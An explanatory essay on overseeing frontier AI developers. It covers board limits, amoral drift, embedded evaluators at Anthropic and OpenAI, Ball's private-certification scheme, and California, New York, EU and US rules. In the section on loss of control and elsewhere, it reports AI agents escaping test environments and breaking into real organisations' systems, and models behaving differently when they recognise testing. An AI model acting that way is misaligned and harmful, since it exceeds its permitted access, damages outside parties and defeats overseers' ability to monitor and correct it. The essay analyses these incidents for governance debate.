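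The complaint, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. If the allegation is true, the state did not get the information it needed to judge the danger, despite that promise and the subpoenas.

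Bonta based the suit on California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which the complaint cites on its first page, rather than on the foundation's duties as a charity. The state could use the same laws against a developer with no nonprofit parent. Suing the foundation alongside the company still puts the foundation's directors in an awkward position, because they must help defend OpenAI against the state while deciding, under terms they agreed with the same state, whether OpenAI's testing is safe enough to continue.

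## The argument that internal oversight fails when developers cannot be steered

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's directors. Many critics doubt that powers like these would survive a serious conflict. Their argument has three premises:

1. Oversight protects the public only if the overseer can change what a developer does.
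2. A developer depends on people and companies that can defeat an insider who opposes a decision they favour, and its rivals can make even a successful objection pointless.
3. These pressures are greatest when a decision is worth a lot of money or a lead over competitors, and such decisions tend to be the most dangerous ones.

If all three premises are true, internal oversight is weakest where the public needs it most. The conclusion depends on the third premise, that dangerous decisions tend to be expensive ones, though critics seldom state it. If dangerous decisions were usually cheap, a board might still be good enough even if it lost every dispute over expensive ones. The premise is plausible because a developer's most capable model is often both its most valuable and the hardest to test.

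### Who makes the argument

Two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 made the best-known version of this argument in The Economist six months later. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had once thought OpenAI could govern itself, but that experience had convinced them self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted*, 2024). In a passage quoted by Time, they applauded the genuine efforts of some companies but expected self-regulation to be unenforceable without outside oversight. They had first-hand knowledge of the problem, but they also had a reason to blame their defeat on profit incentives rather than on their own poor preparation.

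In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But they said broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking, and whistleblower laws helped little because they mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

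The signatories still seemed to think a better-informed board could sometimes do some good, since they asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, as well as with regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

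Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion less than a week after Altman's return. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, they argued that a society that wants to slow the rollout of AI will need "top-down government regulation". In a later paper, Rozenshtein and McDonnell found more uses for unusual company structures, but as a supplement to regulation.

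### Staff who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains in detail how these pressures work. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", perhaps by polluting more. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution accepts the offer anyway, because one vote will hardly affect the outcome and the shareholder feels little responsibility for it. The board foresees this and adopts the dirty strategy itself to stay in control.

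OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of drift by weakening their shareholders. According to the Harvard chapter, they may have "solved for the wrong variable", because the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. An ordinary investor who disagrees with the board can sell or sue, but engineers can leave and take the company's main asset with them.

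Paying people in shares also changes which risks they favour. Suppose a hasty launch is equally likely to triple the share price or to wipe it out. An employee with $1 million in shares would have $1.5 million on average. An employee with only a salary would gain nothing from success and might lose a job if the launch failed. Neither calculation includes harm to the public. The sums at OpenAI were large enough to matter. Its valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares about a year apart, so a fixed percentage stake became worth about 2.8 times as much. Fear of unemployment did little to offset this incentive, because skilled AI developers could easily find other work.

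A director who wants to delay a launch may therefore have to persuade employees who would lose money from the delay and can credibly threaten to quit, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But shares do not determine everything employees do. By July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many of them presumably held shares.

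### Investors and suppliers of computing power

Frontier developers also need enormous amounts of computing power, and some of their suppliers are also investors in them. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI probably took the form of credits for its cloud service. According to the Harvard chapter, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. In 2023 Microsoft put pressure on the board in a different way, by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

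Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that carry no general vote, but they can still have influence as suppliers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. If a director holds back an important model, that also delays revenue Anthropic needs to pay for these agreements.

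In 2024, Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that Anthropic's board might one day have to choose between compromising with a large technology company and letting Anthropic collapse. Even directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably choose the compromise, since a bankrupt developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Repeated often enough, such choices would produce amoral drift even if no one meant to abandon the mission.

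The Harvard chapter discusses ways to weaken these incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it had accidents. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over pay, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. But some dangers would appear only long after the three years, and few people would accept a job that delayed their pay by decades.

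A company could also borrow from investors who share its aims and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. One proposed bond would need no repayment if the company met its social goals. Another would carry low interest but convert to shares, diluting everyone else's stake, if the founders abandoned the mission. Both depend on investors willing to accept worse terms for the sake of safety, and it is hard to imagine such investors covering a computing bill in the hundreds of billions.

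### Founders and the control of information

A board's strongest sanction is to dismiss the chief executive. The threat of dismissal works only if the company can survive it, and OpenAI's executives told the directors in 2023 that the company could not. A founder who knows that staff and investors would leave too can ignore the threat. The board's smaller requests then carry less weight as well, because management has less to fear from refusing them.

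During that crisis, according to Time, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He assured them that it could not, partly because even directors chosen by the trust owe duties to the stockholders. But anything that protects a chief executive from a rash dismissal can also obstruct a justified one. The founders' special share has since strengthened their position further.

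Directors who are willing to confront a founder still need to know when to do so. *A Right to Warn* says that AI companies have substantial private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies, so an outside director may have few people to ask for a second opinion. The developers' own safety teams can help only if they are free to disagree with management. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that teams dedicated to the public good will be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

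A director's own testimony cannot easily show whether this problem exists. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. This is evidence in Altman's favour, and they probably had better access than the earlier directors. But directors who had been given a convincing but incomplete account could have written the same thing in good faith. They would need another source of information, such as staff who report to them directly, to know whether the account was complete.

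### Why rivals are a harder problem

A determined board with loyal staff and patient investors might withstand all these pressures, but it would still have no power over other developers. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation cannot give orders to Google, Meta or xAI, which have no comparable body to protect a mission. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through similar shares. Elon Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, and it is now part of SpaceX, which he also controls.

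Musk's company, xAI, shows the risk of relying on the legal form. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* contrasts xAI's stated mission, to "understand the universe", with a polluting supercomputer it built near a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis and a chatbot that praised Hitler. At all three companies, a controlling founder could probably choose to slow down, but outside directors could hardly force an unwilling founder to do so.

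Axios described the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every developer would rather they all slowed down than all raced. A developer that keeps racing gains a lead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they race. Racing is therefore the better choice for each company whatever its competitors do, so they all race and end up with an outcome that none of them wanted.

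A board that cared nothing about profit would have a similar problem. Suppose, as a made-up example, that four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18.5%. If one board halts its company's work, the chance falls to about 14.3%, so more than three-quarters of the danger remains. If the other three then rush to win its customers and their individual risks rise to 7%, the total is about 19.6%, slightly higher than before the halt. A board member who sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster could therefore vote to continue, especially if they believed the company was more careful than its rivals.

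In September 2026, several leaders of these companies publicly acknowledged the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Amodei worried a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Musk agreed with him. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details still needed work.

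None of the developers offered to stop alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had already concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and allow the government to block unsafe models. In November, Amodei then proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

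These statements matter because they came from chief executives, the people boards are usually expected to restrain. The executives said that the field was moving too fast. If they are right that no company can fix this alone, a board could win every vote and still not get the slower pace it wanted.

The claim is open to suspicion because it excuses each company for continuing and may help the leaders keep their lead. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power at Anthropic. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in front can usually slow down a little without losing its place. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf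 added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model the month before, which shows that a developer can slow one of its own releases, but it cannot make its competitors follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that would let an outside supervisor stop training or releases. Like some treaties, it would take effect only after a set number of parties had signed, so the first developer to sign would not have to stop alone, and a board could support it without giving up much. But the contract would bind only the companies that joined. A developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that lasting oversight will need a law.

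### If the company cannot control its models

A second form of the argument is that if a company cannot reliably control its own AI models, controlling the company is not enough to control the risk. This would apply even if the board had complete authority and the company had no competitors.

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents was one of several such failures. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Such events are hard to find by ordinary inspection. If each incident occupied one transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 97% chance of missing all four.

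A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly warned that stopping an incident now gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing alignment methods at Anthropic, said in September that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Until someone develops a method for doing so, a board cannot direct its staff to use one.

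Even so, the board can refuse to let the developer build or run a model it does not know how to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists several things that determine whether people lose control of a model. Two are technical: how carefully the developer trains the model and how well it can see what the model is doing. A third is whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Directors can influence the decision to hold a model back.

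Weak technical control therefore makes decisions before release more important. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend treating the decision to run an AI system faster than people can respond as irreversible, and requiring two people to approve it beforehand. This would help only if both people understood what they were approving. A government official in their position would face the same difficulty, so the second form of the argument is not by itself a reason to prefer public regulation.

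### Does the argument also defeat regulators?

Much of the first form of the argument also applies to governments. Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, argues in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025) that people inside the industry know far more about AI than regulators do, and learn it much sooner. By the time officials understand a system and put a rule into effect, the companies may have moved on to another. Toner and McCauley themselves warned about regulatory capture and about rules that protect established companies from competition. When the US Department of Homeland Security created an AI safety board in 2024, its 22 members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Google's parent company.

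Governments compete with each other too. Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he considers broader global agreements unlikely. A national regulator could therefore have no more control over foreign developers than Anthropic's board has over OpenAI. Many governments also depend on AI companies for services, investment or tax revenue.

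But other pressures affect a regulator much less than a director. Employees can defeat a board by moving to a rival, but they can't escape a rule that applies to both employers. A founder cannot remove a regulator with a shareholder vote. Most importantly, a national law can make every developer in the country slow down together, which removes the prisoner's dilemma among domestic developers. Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which a monitor invited in by a company cannot do. The argument goes too far if it implies that nobody can oversee AI, but it identifies some advantages of public authority.

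Ferreras draws a different lesson from regulators' lack of knowledge and would give workers their own chamber alongside the investors' board. The two chambers would choose top management together, and workers could veto important strategic decisions. This goes beyond the German system, in which workers elect half the supervisory board of some large companies but investors choose the chair, who has the deciding vote. Her proposal would give power to the people who understand the technology best. But at OpenAI in 2023, a workers' chamber would almost certainly have voted to bring Altman back. If employees' shares are part of the problem, a company would have to change how it pays staff before it could rely on their veto.

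### Small gains and routine decisions

A director who cannot cancel a launch may still be able to obtain another two weeks of testing. The first premise can obscure this by making oversight sound like a choice between stopping a release and accomplishing nothing. Israel told Time that the longer Anthropic's researchers test a model after training, the more confident they can be that a launch is safe, although each week also has a commercial cost. Extra testing could reveal a flaw that persuades management to wait, without the director having to force the decision.

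The best-known failures, at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, also come from extraordinary conflicts. Public evidence over-represents such conflicts because a company has little reason to announce that a director talked it out of a bad idea. These two failures therefore don't show how often insiders succeed in routine matters.

Critics can reply that routine influence depends on what would happen in a crisis. Managers who expect to win a final confrontation have less reason to compromise before it. This is probably true when the two sides want different things. It matters less when managers have overlooked something or would accept a small expense to avoid embarrassment.

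Some of the most dangerous decisions are also easy to improve, contrary to the third premise. Before the Hugging Face attack, a rule that sent warnings about escaped agents to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have been easy to adopt, and no investor or founder would have had an obvious reason to fight it. Internal oversight failed there even though no one needed to block it, which suggests better procedures could prevent some failures of this kind.

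The claim that insiders can never steer a developer is therefore too strong. It is much harder to reject the narrower claim that nobody should rely on internal oversight to stop a decision that a company's staff, funders and founders all want, and that even a perfect board cannot slow the company's competitors. Toner and McCauley wrote something close to this, saying only that self-governance could not "reliably" resist the pressure. The point about competitors follows from the limits of a board's authority, so it needs no evidence from past crises. The point about reliability could be wrong. One well-documented case in which directors or trustees blocked something valuable and dangerous over the objections of everyone else in the company, and kept it blocked, would be good evidence against it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet produced such a case.

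## Independent evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but they struggled to find out what was happening in the company. Roughly the opposite is true of an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who has close to an employee's access to a developer's systems and staff but no vote on what the company does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since made agreements, on quite different terms.

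### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

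Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in this conclusion. But OpenAI's own timeline supports the conclusion, because the early warnings were internal sightings and security alerts, which no test of a finished model would have produced.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun working with access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

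METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. It did neither, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from.

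METR published its first detailed findings from deeper access on November 5, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had little reason to publish this disagreement if its only role were to lend Anthropic credibility.

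However, readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work may have begun under older terms. If it did not, the announced categories limit redactions less than they appear to.

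The assessment still had some effect on public debate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research caused concern in the field, where some people are calling for new regulation. This does not amount to influence over Anthropic's next decision.

Donors fund METR, while developers supply access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from Anthropic to pay its staff. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Because Accenture also helps businesses and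 governments deploy AI, it will find it harder than METR to meet Anthropic's own standard that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. It allows them to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more of the terms:

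| Assessor | Task | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
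| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

None of the four can stop a training run or a release. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

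OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether they get any further access they request. Transluce can publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also criticized the limits on access, telling NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

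The rules on conversations may be the most damaging restriction. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who approaches them, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a warning therefore cannot raise it with the assessors in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

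*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about a release planned for the following week, because the public could not read the finding until after the release.

One of Transluce's terms could partly make up for these limits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee. The committee depends on others for information, which the evaluators can provide even though they have no authority themselves. If the committee reads these reports promptly and is willing to act on them, the two could be considerably stronger together than either is alone.

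Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and noted that the company had invited them voluntarily. He still concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise, and the published terms support his conclusion.

### What bank examiners have that evaluators lack

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out the features that make bank supervision work. The state or a levy pays the examiners, so a bank cannot stop paying them when it dislikes their conclusions. They can also escalate from a question to a warning and then an order, and the bank knows what comes next. Supervisors' strongest powers are to freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence. They use the milder powers far more often, but banks take a warning seriously because an order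 could follow.

Without these powers, an evaluator is closer to an auditor. Auditors can fail badly when they depend on their clients. For example, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it millions, and both firms collapsed.

METR avoids the most obvious form of this dependence, but Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

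Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which gave METR stronger publication rights than Gyges might have expected. The objection about revocable authority still applies, because METR works inside Anthropic only with the company's consent. An earlier METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said METR had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

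Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would turn evaluators into supervisors. Developers would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so that no company paid its own evaluators. An evaluator's concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of this process, someone outside the chief executive's control could stop a few listed actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents work outside a test environment.

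Such a contract has a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among its members, examined a member when rumours spread about it. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. But a bank needed the clearing house to do business with other banks, whereas a developer that left a safety contract could keep training and selling its models. Even in banking, statutory supervision later replaced the clearing house's.

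### Giving private assessors legal standing

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a different solution, in which the government licenses private regulators and rewards developers that submit to them. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials with relevant expertise and appointed outsiders. The commission licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
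2. A developer chooses one of these bodies and applies for certification. The body writes its own safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, the developer gains protection from tort claims, meaning lawsuits over injury or damage to property, when the harm comes from someone else's misuse of its models. It loses this "safe harbour" if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
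4. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that fails to comply.
5. The commission audits the private bodies periodically and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

Joining would be voluntary. Ball wants several bodies to compete because he doubts that anyone yet knows the best way to oversee AI, and he expects AI itself to make new methods possible. One body might specialise in open models and another in small companies. He also wants certification to cover the whole company instead of individual models, because models change constantly. The standards could therefore apply to internal testing and research as well as releases.

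The case for the safe harbour rests on an analogy with other basic technologies. If a criminal uses the telephone to defraud people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that general intelligence can be misused in even more ways. Ball also argues that leaving the matter to lawsuits would let judges and juries without special expertise write the first real standards for AI, one case at a time. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded.

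But a developer can make its models harder to misuse by training them to refuse criminals, which a phone company does not do with its network. Full immunity would give the developer less reason to do more than the certifier required. It could also leave victims with nobody to sue except a criminal who has no money or whom the police cannot find. Ball suggests two softer versions, in which the protection could stop above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

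A developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders, a case that closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could not have used certification to avoid a lawsuit from Hugging Face. This limit is sensible, but it means the reward for joining has little to do with loss of control, the risk that most worries many safety researchers.

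Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification of this kind. Fathom supported SB 813, a bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025. Under the bill as introduced, the state attorney general, rather than a commission as in Ball's proposal, would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and could revoke that approval. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it did not, it lapsed when the 2025–26 legislative session ended on November 30, 2026.

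### Choosing the most lenient assessor

If private regulators compete, developers may choose the one that asks least of them. There are only a few frontier developers, so each would be a major client. If a private body certified four companies that paid similar fees, losing one would cost it about a quarter of its income.

Ball's main answer is the collective penalty in the last step. If a lenient body lets one developer cause a disaster, the commission can revoke the body's licence and expose its other clients to lawsuits, so careful companies should avoid it. Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $500 million. If the chance of revocation is 2% a year, the expected loss is $10 million, so the developer still saves money by choosing the lenient body. At 5%, the expected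 loss rises to $25 million, which is more than the saving.

The commission might also struggle to revoke a lax body's licence if nearly every developer had chosen that body, which is when the penalty would matter most. Revocation would remove protection from almost the whole industry at once, and developers could guess that officials would hesitate. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and means it only for serious misconduct. One option, drawn from bank supervision, is to add smaller penalties that the commission could use early and often, such as barring a body from taking new clients.

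American stockbrokers work under a stricter form of private regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members, writes and enforces their rules. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve those rules and can review FINRA's penalties. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so they cannot choose a more lenient regulator or go without one. Ball's framework gives up both safeguards to allow experimentation. He denies his commission broad rulemaking powers because he fears political interference.

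A mixed design could keep some of the competition. The commission could set a minimum standard that every private body had to enforce, or assign developers to bodies instead of letting them choose. Either change would make it harder for developers to get lenient treatment, but it would also give officials more of the power that Ball wants to keep from them. Even then, the private body's strongest sanction would be to withdraw a developer's protection from lawsuits, and a developer that valued a release more than that protection could go ahead.

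## How regulation and the courts act on a developer

A developer cannot withdraw from a law that applies to it, as it can from a private certifier's scheme. For the law to change what the developer does, several things usually have to happen in order. Officials must learn about a danger, which is why most AI laws begin with a duty to disclose. Someone must check what the company discloses, by inspecting its records or testing its models. Officials then need the power to order a change, and a penalty that makes compliance the better choice. Finally, a court can review the order or the penalty. Courts can also act first, when a state or a private group sues.

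Most rules for frontier developers cover only part of this chain. California and New York rely on disclosure and modest fines. The European Union's rules cover all of it, but by early December 2026 the EU had gone no further than requesting information. The US federal government has no statute on frontier AI, yet it is the only one of the four known to have forced a frontier model off the market.

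### Two state laws built on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law also extends whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

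The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk broadly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it.

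Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and so decides much of what it must do for safety. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its framework, fails to publish or send a required document, or makes a prohibited false statement. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy answered mainly to its board and its critics. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can hardly punish a company for going ahead with a release if its framework says only that it "may" delay one.

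According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. An agent that escapes a test environment without injuring anyone might therefore fall outside those categories, although officials could learn a great deal from a near miss.

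SB 53 requires disclosure and provides for fines, but it doesn't let any official inspect a model or order a developer to delay one. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but he based his suit over the Hugging Face attack on older laws, perhaps because they let a judge order a company to change its practices.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the last amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation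 and $3 million for later ones.

New York's main addition is a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, that will administer the law and can write rules under it. A statute can't fully specify what a useful incident report contains, and the office can revise its rules as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. That option could weaken New York's reporting if the federal standards are weak.

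### Powers in Brussels and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. However, the Act exempts research activities, and nobody yet knows how much of a developer's internal testing that exemption covers.

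The federal arrangement in the United States looks much weaker on paper. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified and concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

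A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for departing from it.

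| Rule | Trigger | What officials can do | Maximum penalty | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A large developer breaks its own framework, omits a required document or makes a prohibited false statement | Receive reports and sue for fines | $1 million per violation | No inspection and no power to halt a model |
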